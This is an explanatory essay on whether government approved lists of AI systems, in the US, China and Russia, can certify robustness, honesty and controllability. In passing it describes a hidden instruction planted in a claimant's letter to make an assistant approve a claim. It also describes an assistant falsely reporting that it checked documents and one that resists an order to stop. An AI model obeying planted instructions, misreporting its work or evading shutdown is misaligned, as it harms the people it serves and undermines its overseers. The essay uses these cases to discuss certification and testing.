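# Can government-approved lists of trusted AI systems certify safety properties that matter?

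## How an approved list works, from application to listing

An approved list is a government's list of products that its offices may buy or use, or that have passed a check the government runs. Governments have kept such lists for more than two decades for firewalls, operating systems and smartcards, and since the early 2010s for cloud services. They have now begun to keep them for AI systems. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a paper that draws on the author's time as an evaluator in an accredited US laboratory, explains that governments use these lists mainly because an agency buying a product such as a router has no practical way to audit its internals, so it relies on somebody else's examination.

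A product's entry on the list is called its listing. Many listings, but not all, are based on a certification, which is an authorised body's formal statement that the product met stated requirements when an assessor (a laboratory or firm) examined it.

### Four kinds of list

Some approved lists restrict what government agencies can buy. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), an office of the US National Security Agency (NSA), keeps a Product Compliant List. According to the Defense Department inspector general's advisory *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), federal policy requires agency heads to choose commercial products for national security systems from that list. National security systems are the computers used for intelligence work, military command and weapons. A vendor whose firewall isn't on the list has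 no regular way to sell it for those systems, however good it is. The NSA also keeps a narrower list of components for classified systems, the *CSfC Components List*, which for some technologies requires security features that are optional for the first list.

Other lists only record certificates. Any buyer can consult the international list of products certified under Common Criteria, a security standard described below, and choose whether to rely on it. Canada's national cyber security agency, the Cyber Centre, recommends the list to system designers as a first step, but its *Common Criteria* page also warns buyers to weigh the vendor's reputation, reliability and country of origin. The same certificate can therefore be a mild recommendation to a hospital and, because of a separate purchasing rule, a condition of sale to the US military.

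A third sort of list records facts that companies report about themselves or their products. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of food facilities that supply the US market, which file their name, address, contact details and food categories with the Food and Drug Administration. The paper proposes a similar register for the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, developers would report its size, its training data, the computing power used to train it and the results of their own evaluations. They would then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The proposal deliberately leaves out licences and mandatory standards. The register would give the government information about the industry and a named party to hold responsible. However, the paper also proposes that businesses use only registered models. Businesses then couldn't use a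 model without an entry, even though an entry would show only that someone had filed the information. Other registers also combine filing with a need for permission. Under the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, suppliers register substances with safety data, authorities evaluate the submissions, and substances of high concern need special authorisation.

Finally, there are lists of vendors with agreed contract terms. A central purchasing office negotiates prices and conditions with a company once, and other agencies then order under that agreement, as with the US General Services Administration's Multiple Award Schedule. This makes purchases quicker because much of the bargaining is already done. The purchasing office has looked at the company's prices, standing and acceptance of government terms, but it may not have tested the product.

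### Common Criteria, step by step

Common Criteria, in use since about 2000, is the main international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. An evaluation begins with the Security Target, a document in which the vendor specifies which part of the product will be examined and which security functions it claims that part has. The laboratory examines only what the Security Target covers.

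Vendors usually start from a Protection Profile, a template of baseline requirements that exists for many classes of product, such as virtual private networks and operating systems. Under the US scheme, a Security Target must match its profile requirement for requirement. Schemes elsewhere also grade evaluations by assurance level, with higher levels bringing closer scrutiny at a higher price.

The vendor then hires an accredited laboratory, of which the United States had nine in 2025. The vendor and laboratory agree on which features to test, and NIAP does not require them to test every feature. For example, DoD OIG notes that when a network device also serves as a virtual private network, they may agree to test only one of the two uses.

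To test the product, the evaluators follow the vendor's setup guide to put it in the evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings that the certificate will cover. Then they check the product against its Security Target. If the document lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods that a device will accept), they open connections and count how many the device offers. Patel describes the sort of evaluation in which it offers only nine. The evaluators also present the device with deliberately broken digital certificates to see whether it rejects them, and they search public records for known vulnerabilities.

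The laboratory sends its report to the national scheme, the government body that oversees evaluations (NIAP in the United States). The scheme's validators review the report and the supporting documents for accuracy and completeness. If they are satisfied, the scheme issues a certificate, publishes the Security Target and a summary report, and adds the product to the national and international lists. It does not publish the laboratory's full technical report. The whole process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

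Recognition abroad makes the expense bearable for vendors. The Common Criteria portal lists 36 member countries, of which 18 issue certificates and 18 only accept them. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page, recognition covers only assurance levels 1 and 2, or up to level 4 if the evaluation used a Protection Profile that an international technical community developed. Within the European Union, a single scheme, the EUCC, has replaced the national schemes, which have been unable to issue new certificates since March 2026, according to *One Year of EUCC* by the testing company atsec.

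An individual listing is short and specific. For example, one entry in sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database, a research tool that collects these records, is for "Juniper Networks Junos OS 24.2R2 for EX4400", a single release of an operating system for one line of network switches. It has a start date of 1 June 2026 and an end date two years later. In *sec-certs*, the study behind the database, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) found that most certificates were no longer active, with 3,725 archived and 1,631 active.

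In Patel's account, the certificate covers "this specific product version, in this specific evaluated configuration", examined against the requirements in the product's own Security Target. It does not extend to the next version or guarantee that the product is free of vulnerabilities, and researchers have found serious ones in certified products. A vendor can draw the evaluation boundary to exclude the features its customers use most, and the product can still be certified. The Cyber Centre adds that certification is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

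### FedRAMP, step by step

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that US federal agencies use. Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. In December 2011 the government's chief information officer, Steven VanRoekel, issued a memorandum to address this, *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*. It called for one set of security requirements, independent third-party assessors, and a shared store of assessment files that every agency could use. The slogan was "do once, use many times". Congress put the programme into law in 2022, and in 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the 2011 memorandum with a new one.

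For most of FedRAMP's history, cloud providers have most often used the agency route. A provider finds an agency that wants its service and pays an assessor to check the service against the federal requirements. The agency reviews the result, and if a senior official accepts the risk, they sign an authorization to operate. The file then goes to FedRAMP for a final review. Providers can also use the program route, which requires no sponsoring agency because FedRAMP makes the decision itself.

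The FedRAMP Marketplace, a public website, lists services that are under review as well as those that have passed, so a listing is easy to misread. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that the Justice Department's approval of Microsoft's GCC High cloud suite in early 2020 put the product on the Marketplace as "in process" before FedRAMP had started its own review. Even then, the listing worked as free advertising. Under the current rules, a provider must be on the Marketplace before it may apply, so appearing there before passing is part of the design.

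Those rules, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, took effect in July 2026 and bind everyone from 1 January 2027. Certification has four classes, from A, with minimal assurance, to D, with significant assurance. The application procedure in FedRAMP (2026) now emphasises recent evidence. A provider seeking Class B must submit a file that it has checked within the previous seven days and an independent assessment no more than three months old. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, an assessor may review only the changes since. FedRAMP (2026) also defines two types of certification: the older, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans, and the newer, 20x, mainly on measured outcomes. The agency route remains available only for Rev5, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the end date for new Rev5 certification applications.

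The rules also changed the official label from "FedRAMP authorization" to "FedRAMP Certification". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many people, inside and outside government, mistook an authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across all federal agencies.

OMB's *M-24-15 Section IV. The FedRAMP Authorization Process* requires agencies to presume that the security assessment in a listed service's FedRAMP file is adequate, as long as the provider keeps up its continuing obligations. An agency can set the presumption aside if it has a demonstrable need for more, or if it finds the file "wholly or substantially deficient". Each agency must still make its own decision to use the service, but one that wants to ask further questions has the burden of justifying them.

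FedRAMP follows a running service over time, while Common Criteria examines one fixed version. In that respect, FedRAMP seems the better model for AI. However, its assessors examine how well the provider protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the service and its data, so a chatbot could meet every requirement and still give a caseworker invented answers.

### What an AI system consists of

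When an official types a question into an AI assistant, at least four components shape the reply. The weights, which are what people usually mean by "the model", are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and turn input text into output text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider, or the company that built the assistant, places before the user's words, generally out of the user's sight. Filters are separate programs that screen the input and output and block or alter some of it. Tools let the model take actions such as searching the web, running code, opening a file or sending an email.

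Each component changes what the whole system does. Even if the model's weights stay the same, a looser filter lets through answers that a stricter one would block. Connecting an assistant to a mail server lets it send a bad email that it could previously only write.

Usually all of this runs on the provider's computers. The agency's software sends text and a model's name to an internet address and receives text back. If the provider puts new weights behind that name, rewrites the system prompt or adjusts a filter, the agency's next question goes to the altered system. The agency has nothing to install and often no chance to refuse the change. With a router, by contrast, an administrator normally has to load new software or at least allow it. Some providers offer dated versions whose weights stay the same for a while, though the filters around them may still change. An agency that downloads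 openly published weights and runs them on its own machines can keep the whole system unchanged, but it then has to maintain that system itself.

FedRAMP calls it "drift" when a service moves away from the condition in which the assessor saw it. The programme also has rules on which changes a provider must report. Hosted AI systems routinely change in this way.

### Three properties, and what a listing would have to show

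Robustness means behaving as intended even when inputs are unusual or hostile. For example, an AI assistant in a benefits office might read claimants' letters, answer caseworkers' questions and update records. If a claimant hides an instruction in white text in a letter to mark the claim as approved, a robust assistant summarises the letter and leaves the claim unchanged.

An honest AI system does not state what it takes to be false or mislead people in other ways. If a caseworker asks whether an assistant checked all forty documents in a file and it opened only three, an honest assistant says so. An assistant that gives last year's income limit because its training data ended too early is inaccurate but not dishonest. To test for honesty, an assessor needs a way to find out what the system takes to be true, which is much harder than checking whether its answers are correct.

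Controllability means accepting correction, limits and shutdown from authorised people. For example, if an administrator orders a controllable assistant to stop while it is halfway through changing ten thousand records, it stops, leaves no process running in the background and does not try to finish the job another way.

A listing gives a buyer evidence of a property such as robustness only if robust systems get onto the list more often than fragile ones, and the evidence is stronger when the difference is larger. The odds that a listed system is robust equal the odds before listing, multiplied by the pass rate of robust systems and divided by the pass rate of fragile ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all applicants are robust. If the check passes 90% of the robust systems and 80% of the fragile ones, a listed system has a 53% chance of being robust, so the buyer has learned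 almost nothing. If it still passes 90% of the robust systems but only 10% of the fragile ones, the chance is 90%.

For a check to have that second result, the assessor has to test for the property itself, with a test that fragile, dishonest or uncontrollable systems tend to fail, and has to be free to fail the vendor paying for the assessment. The system the caseworker uses has to behave like the one tested in the laboratory. The listing also has to be published while that version is still in service, and someone has to remove it once it is no longer true.

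## Stating what a listing claims

Before anyone can test an AI system for an approved list, someone has to write down what the listing will claim. The assessor needs that text to know what to test, and the buyer needs it to know what the result covers. Officials who later want to remove the product also need it, so they can point to a specific statement that is no longer true. This step is easy to skip with AI because people can mistake words like "trusted" and "approved" for a claim. US and Chinese lists use such words for anything from agreed contract terms to acceptable answers about politics.

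### How a certificate shrinks to one bit

A Common Criteria certificate is a narrow claim about one version of a product in one configuration. Patel points out that the laboratory knows much more by the end of an evaluation, including which requirements it tested hard, which it tested lightly, and how far its search for vulnerabilities went. Some of this is in the published documents, which buyers rarely open, and some is in the technical report, which they never see. The purchasing officer learns only whether the product is certified, which is one bit of information.

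A network device's certificate doesn't show that some of its functions were tested less thoroughly than others. Many of these devices both accept connections from other machines and start their own. Evaluators can easily test how a device accepts connections, because they control the machine at the other end. To test how it starts them, they have to make the device open connections with settings they choose, and many products offer no way to do this. Patel describes copying test tools onto the device itself to get around the problem. Testing of how devices start connections therefore tends to be less thorough.

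Patel thinks buyers overestimate vulnerability analysis more than any other part of an evaluation. When they read that a product underwent penetration testing, they imagine skilled attackers spending weeks on it. In an evaluation based on a Protection Profile, evaluators search public sources for known flaws and test whether those flaws affect the product. The evaluators assume an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Patel cites a certified PIN-entry device whose evaluators had not considered any attack as cheap as the one that defeated it. Researchers cut a small hole in the case and hooked a paperclip onto an internal communication line.

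Vendors can also narrow a claim by assigning a function to someone else. If the Security Target specifies that the customer's directory will check passwords, password checking becomes an assumption, and the laboratory doesn't test it. An AI vendor could do the same by specifying that a caseworker will check every answer before acting on it. The assessor would then have no reason to test whether the answers were true.

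The information exists but doesn't accompany the certificate, and Patel doesn't accuse anyone of deceit. The paper is qualitative, and its first-hand evidence comes from one evaluator's work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, so it explains how buyers make mistakes but doesn't measure how often.

### The GSA's approved vendors

In August 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA) added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to its list of approved AI vendors through the Multiple Award Schedule. The listing means that the government has agreed terms on which agencies may order these products. Trade rules in Schedule contracts also limit which countries products may come from, so the listing provides some information about origin. It doesn't show how often an assistant invents an answer, or whether a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter can take control of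 it.

### FedRAMP's five criteria

Later that month FedRAMP began moving certain AI services to the front of its queue. The policy, which FedRAMP (2025) put into effect on 18 August, applies to conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. To get priority, a service has to meet all five of these criteria:

- It has the account features that large organisations expect, including single sign-on, automated creation and removal of accounts, access rights that depend on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
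- It guarantees data separation and protection. If the provider trains a model on a customer's data, information from that training stays in the customer's environment unless the customer authorises its release.
- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council has specifically recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule.
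- It can meet the requirements for a FedRAMP 20x authorization within two months of being accepted for priority.

None of the five criteria covers how the model behaves in use. Only the data criterion mentions a model, and it is about where information may go.

In autumn 2025 the page listed one prioritised service, ChatGPT Enterprise, and FedRAMP planned to add others as they met the criteria. According to the entry, ChatGPT Enterprise had the required features, data guarantees, demand and contract, and OpenAI planned to complete an authorization at the "Low" level by early November. The listing therefore meant that FedRAMP had prioritised the service but had not yet finished assessing its security.

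The criteria also require a service to be on the GSA's Schedule before it can get priority from FedRAMP. A buyer who sees both may count two endorsements, even though the Schedule listing is about contract terms and the FedRAMP priority partly repeats it.

This is a reasonable rule for ordering a queue, since FedRAMP's job is cloud security and agencies wanted chatbots quickly. The problem is how officials described it. In GSA's announcement, Federal Acquisition Service commissioner Josh Gruenbaum called the priority reviews a critical step in deploying "trusted AI tools" across government. Thomas Shedd, who led GSA's technology arm, was more precise in the same announcement, describing technologies vetted against FedRAMP's security standards. An agency head who remembers only Gruenbaum's phrase will think the government has examined the AI, when it has examined the service that delivers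 it.

### The White House framework for frontier models

The White House has a separate framework for testing frontier models, the most capable AI models. It comes from the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities, roughly their skill at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. The director of the NSA designates models that reach a set threshold as "covered frontier models".

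Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government select those partners together. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

The designation is thus a claim about what a model can do. Two models with the same hacking skills would get the same designation, even if one obeyed its operators and the other evaded them. The designation isn't a mark of approval either, since a model is covered because it is powerful enough to worry about. A buyer who hears that a model "went through the White House process" can infer that officials had a chance to examine it, but not that they found it safe.

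The administration finished the framework by 1 August and reviewed it with invited companies on 4 August, without publishing it. Journalists have reported some of the contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the government would keep models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who accesses them, and officials from several offices would take part in the review. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that the text is supposed to set terms for confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, and that the threshold for covered models is classified. These provisions mostly protect a model from theft or leaks during the review, and none of them covers how the model treats its users.

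Open models, whose weights anyone can download, seem to fall outside the framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the vetting would not apply to open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) gives a narrower version, that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them. Its examples are Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, both from Chinese companies. On either account, an agency that downloads a cheap open model should not expect to learn anything about it from the framework. The lack of a review would not count against the model, because nobody was expected to submit it.

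#### Trusted partners are companies

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a programme that gives companies access to the most advanced models before the public gets them. The list names only companies, so it would be a further mistake to read "trusted partner" as a judgement about a model. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a bank gets early access, officials have decided to let it use a powerful tool, perhaps to find flaws in its own systems before criminals do, but they have not certified that the tool will behave well in use.

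#### The fight over disclosure

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing in a letter first reported by Semafor that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process". Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed the text with selected technology companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

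On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Protect Democracy argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would be useful for only a matter of weeks, because new models were already going through the review.

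The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September and when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system on 13 October. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a little-known news site, describes the government's index of the withheld documents. The index lists the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages to AI laboratories naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials withheld the messages partly because the names came from confidential customer lists, which fits the view that the trusted partners are companies. They also argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*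 confirms the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

There may be good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since developers who saw it could train their models to score just under the threshold. That argument is weaker for withholding an explanation of what a completed review means, because buyers could use the explanation without seeing the test questions.

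#### The September commitment

Another White House initiative comes closer to the properties that matter. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that they agreed to independent audits and to internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend). President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the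 end of the month. By signing, a company only promises to run itself in a certain way, but an approved list could use the auditors' findings if they publish specific ones about specific models.

### China's registration of generative AI

In China, whether a service gets onto the list depends partly on its model's answers. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other government bodies, apply to services offered to the public but not to a company's purely internal tools. Public services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of registered services and the companies behind them.

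The test's content comes from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five categories. The provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk. Multiplying those minimums by the number of risks gives the last column below.

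| Category of risk | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 100 |
| Infringing other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in services with special security needs, such as medical information | 2 | 40 |

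The minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider can choose how to distribute the other 870 questions. For the assessment, it draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test which questions the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, covering the first two categories of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, image, culture and history, as well as gender, age and health. It may refuse no more than 5% of the sample from this bank. A provider therefore can't pass by making its model decline every question about politics.

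How much of this is political depends on what one counts. Three of the 31 risks are directly about the state: inciting subversion, harming national security or the country's image, and inciting separatism. They account for at least 150 of the 2,000 questions. The "core socialist values" category also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, which many other governments want chatbots to avoid. The refusal tests are more political, because they also check that the model will talk about China's system and history.

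A registration thus supports the claim that, on questions the provider wrote, the model mostly gave acceptable answers and mostly refused when it should. This claim is about the content of the answers, not the model's honesty. A model could give the official account of a disputed event even if its internal beliefs contradicted it, and an examiner would mark the answer as acceptable. On such questions the test may even favour a less honest model. The inaccuracy category comes closer to testing honesty, but it covers wrong answers rather than insincere ones and has the fewest required questions.

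The 2024 document also sets requirements for training data, including consent for the use of personal information, and requires a provider that builds on another company's model to use a registered one. Providers must monitor for malicious input, but the document sets no pass rate for resisting it, so registration does not establish that a model resists attack.

The one-bit problem also affects apps that call a registered model. Such an app has to show users the model's name and registration number, but the app's own instructions and filters may make it behave differently from the service that passed.

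### Narrow claims and broad readings

Narrow claims are useful because someone can check them, whereas no laboratory could refute the statement that an assistant is "trusted". If a device offers fewer cipher suites than its Security Target lists, the vendor has to correct the document or the product. An AI listing could be equally exact. A hypothetical listing might record that a named version of an assistant, with a named system prompt and set of filters, followed hidden instructions in no more than 2% of 5,000 test letters. A second laboratory could then repeat the test and dispute the listing if it got 9%.

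Stating a listing's claim exactly also forces people to decide what would count as success. Most security requirements are that something must not happen, so evaluators try to make it happen and check that the product prevents it. Patel stresses that the product must do so for the right reason. An assistant that leaves a claim unchanged because it couldn't open a letter has not resisted the instruction hidden in that letter, but vague wording in the listing would let the result count as a pass.

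But buyers read narrow claims broadly, even when officials word them carefully. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) predicts that banks and other regulated companies could treat the voluntary White House assessment as something close to a seal of inspection. They would then be treating a measurement of hacking skill as a general endorsement. The article has no evidence that banks are doing this yet. There is stronger evidence from FedRAMP, which changed its official label because of similar misreadings. A vendor can exploit such misreadings by seeking a listing for something easy, such as single sign-on, and letting customers assume the listing covers more.

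Each listing could name the properties that nobody examined next to the ones that somebody did. Some buyers would still ignore this, but a purchasing officer could find out whether anyone had tested an assistant's honesty without opening a 100-page report. This would be a better remedy than making broader claims, because listing a system as "trustworthy" doesn't help buyers if the assessor can't test for that.

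The table below does this for the lists described so far. "In part" means the scheme examines only some aspect of the property. The White House marks are based on the June order because the framework itself is secret. "Origin" means the country a product or its underlying model comes from. It is also an issue for Russia's proposed register of trusted models.

| List | What an entry covers | Robustness | Honesty | Controllability | Data security | Origin |
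|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version of a product | In part: claimed security functions | No | No | In part: claimed security functions | No |
| GSA Multiple Award Schedule | A vendor's offer and its terms | No | No | No | No product test required | In part: trade rules |
| FedRAMP AI priority list | A place in the queue | No | No | No | In part: guarantees before assessment | No |
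| FedRAMP certification | A cloud service | No test of model behaviour | No | No | Yes | No |
| White House covered models | A model's cyber capabilities | No | No | No | No | No |
| White House trusted partners | A company given early access | Not a list of models | Not a list of models | Not a list of models | Criteria unpublished | Criteria unpublished |
| China's generative AI registration | A service offered to the public | In part: monitoring for malicious input | In part: accuracy in some services | No | In part: training data and personal information | In part: registered base model (2024 text) |

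## Keeping origin and industrial policy apart from safety

A product's origin is easier to check than its behaviour. Company records show who owns a developer, and a site visit shows where its servers are, but somebody has to design a test to find out whether an assistant follows hidden instructions. Governments also care about origin for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as supporting domestic companies. A list can serve those aims openly, but when officials call a product "trusted" after checking only its origin, buyers may assume that they checked its behaviour too.

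In 2026, Russia's government drafted a register of "trusted" AI models with security checks by state agencies, then dropped it and kept two statuses that depend mainly on who develops a model and where it runs.

### Russia's software registers

Russia's Unified Register of domestic software is based on a government decree of November 2015. According to the law firm KKMP's guide *Требования к программному обеспечению и моделям искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a law that took effect on 1 March 2026 requires software used in critical information infrastructure (the computer systems behind services such as energy, transport and banking) to be in the Unified Register or in a new list of software that companies develop for their own use.

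The criteria for the in-house list are an example of an origin test. The rights holder must be the Russian state, a Russian citizen or an organisation under Russian control. A company meets this condition if Russians hold more than 50% of the votes. The rights holder must own the rights worldwide and for their full term, and it may not pay foreigners for rights or development services. The source code must be stored in Russia, along with the systems that compile the software and manage its licences. A product also can't join the list if the register of Russian or Eurasian Economic Union software already contains something with similar functions. That last rule makes sense as industrial policy because it steers companies towards domestic products already on the market, but having a competitor doesn't make a program less secure.

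The same law created a register of trusted software. Listed products get preference in purchasing, and they get the highest priority in tenders for the most important infrastructure sites. KKMP concludes that a bidder without a listed product effectively loses whenever a listed alternative is available. Many buyers also need a federal body's permission to buy foreign software for these sites.

A product must already be in one of the other two lists before it can become trusted, so Russian origin is a precondition. The register then adds requirements that do bear on security:

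- The developer has to track vulnerabilities automatically and fix each one within 30 days of its publication in a state database of threats.
- Updates need the user's consent and have to come from servers in Russia.
- The developer must be able to build and test the software in an isolated environment in Russia, with full access to the source code.
- An accredited test centre has to confirm that the product meets the register's requirements.

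The rule on updates would be valuable for hosted AI systems because it would let an agency refuse a change. But the agency could still consent to a change without knowing whether the new version is safer than the old one.

The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which keeps the threat database, separately sets security requirements and certifies products that protect information. Software needs a security certificate for the trusted register only if it has security functions. A word processor could therefore be "trusted" without one, based on its Russian ownership and the test centre's examination.

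### The trusted models in the March draft

The Ministry of Digital Development published its AI bill on 18 March 2026. The bill had three categories of model, two of which, "sovereign" and "national", were to come from Russian developers working in Russia. The distinction between these two was so unclear that law firms read it differently. KKMP thought national models could use some foreign training data, while another guide, *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), found identical requirements for both.

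The third category was the trusted model. State information systems, and important infrastructure sites belonging to state bodies, would have been allowed to use only models from a register of trusted ones. To get in, a model had to meet three conditions:

- It met security requirements set by FSTEC and the Federal Security Service (FSB). According to KKMP, the check would look for vulnerabilities, for undeclared capabilities (functions that the documentation leaves out, such as a back door) and for resistance to outside interference.
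- It processed data only in Russia.
- It met quality requirements set by the regulator of the sector that would use it, such as the central bank for finance.

None of these conditions concerned the developer's nationality. An American assistant running on servers abroad would have failed the second, but a Chinese open model running in a Moscow data centre could in principle have met all three. Soluyanov (2026) writes in *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* that the May version of the bill still let foreign systems earn trusted status if they met the information security requirements. Sovereign and national models could also join the register, but not automatically. The draft thus treated origin and security separately, as a buyer would want.

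It would not have covered all three properties a buyer needs to know about. Resistance to outside interference is close to robustness, but a check designed for ordinary software might test the server and not whether the model follows instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. Only the sector quality requirements could have covered honesty, and nobody had written them. *Закон об ИИ в России* points out that there would have been no common quality standard, and that it was unclear how a model used in several sectors would prove its quality. For controllability, the draft placed a duty on operators rather than on the model. They had to suspend a system immediately if they found that it threatened life, health or state security. Operators can fulfil that duty only if the system stops when they tell it to, which an assessor would need to test.

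### The objections, and what the final law kept

More than 150 experts commented on the draft before the consultation closed on 15 April. Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs* (2026), citing the business news outlet RBC, reports that the sovereign and national categories drew the most criticism. The oil company Rosneft called the requirements technically unworkable because Russia lacked enough open Russian-language data and computing infrastructure. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the Association of European Businesses and the Association of Digital Platforms objected that no model in Russia met the criteria, because all of them relied on foreign components and open datasets. Experts also objected to the rule limiting some users to trusted models.

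Lawyers had other complaints. Evgeniy Sukhanov, a civil law scholar at Moscow State University, argued in *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization* (2026) that the draft made developers and operators liable only if they were at fault, whereas the Civil Code makes the owner of a dangerous object pay even for accidental harm. He also criticised the free use of copyrighted works. A presidential council on civil legislation raised similar concerns about the Civil Code and copyright.

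In June the government circulated a version with 13 articles instead of 21. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that this version dropped both trusted models and the requirement to train sovereign and national models only on Russian data. The State Duma passed the bill on 8 July, and the president signed it later that month as Federal Law 243-FZ.

The evidence that business lobbying removed the security checks is weak. The ministry took up some of the companies' proposals, but the May version, which came out after the consultation, still had the trusted register. The final law also kept the requirement that models comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", although the Association of European Businesses had argued that ideas such as "the strong family" are not legal categories and can't be used to decide whether a model may enter the market. Denuo's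 law firm update *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the removal of trusted models to the presidential council's criticism, but the criticisms it describes are about the Civil Code and copyright, so they don't explain why the security checks were removed.

bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch and a lobbyist for the Russian IT sector, who accused the bill of "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and of cementing the dominance of two developers, Sberbank and Yandex. Kasperskaya was right that the law contains no security test comparable to the one in the March draft, but "ignoring" is too strong. According to the law firm Pepeliaev Group's summary, *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), developers of sovereign and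 national models have to take measures to secure them, set rules for operating them and keep enough technical documentation for someone to assess whether the models are safe to use. The law leaves most of the details of these duties to later regulations.

### What "sovereign" and "national" mean now

The law applies to models with at least a billion parameters. For either status, Russians must control the developer, and the model must answer requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. Control again means more than half the votes, so a foreign partner could own a large minority share.

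A Russian developer has to carry out every stage of a sovereign model's development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model can include foreign components, including another company's model, if they have an open-source licence. The Russian developer then has to determine and change the model's "essential characteristics". Draft rules that the ministry published on 27 November add that the developer must be able to retrain the model freely, according to Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026).

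The second status exists because Russian developers depend on foreign models. bne IntelliNews reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five Russian models and concluded that all except Sberbank's GigaChat were built on Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex acknowledges in its documentation that it trained its Alice AI model starting from Qwen's weights, which was about ten times faster than starting from random ones. GigaChat's developers acknowledged taking inspiration from the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. The law expressly permits national models to draw on foreign ones in these ways, so a buyer would be wrong to assume that a "national" model was made in Russia from the start.

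The model's answers also matter for both statuses. Antipov (2026), in *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки*, described the procedure under discussion in August. The developer would run its own tests on the model and submit the results with a description of the model's architecture and filters. An accredited laboratory would review this submission and could run spot checks, using benchmarks that the state and industry still had to prepare. The laboratory would also insert malicious commands into the input to try to make the model break its restrictions. The FSB and FSTEC would separately check the security of models intended for state systems.

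The November draft changes parts of this plan. It names one laboratory, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, to check whether a model complies with the law and fits the "cultural context". The ministry would then ask the security bodies to agree, and a government commission would make the final decision. Approved models would go into a public register.

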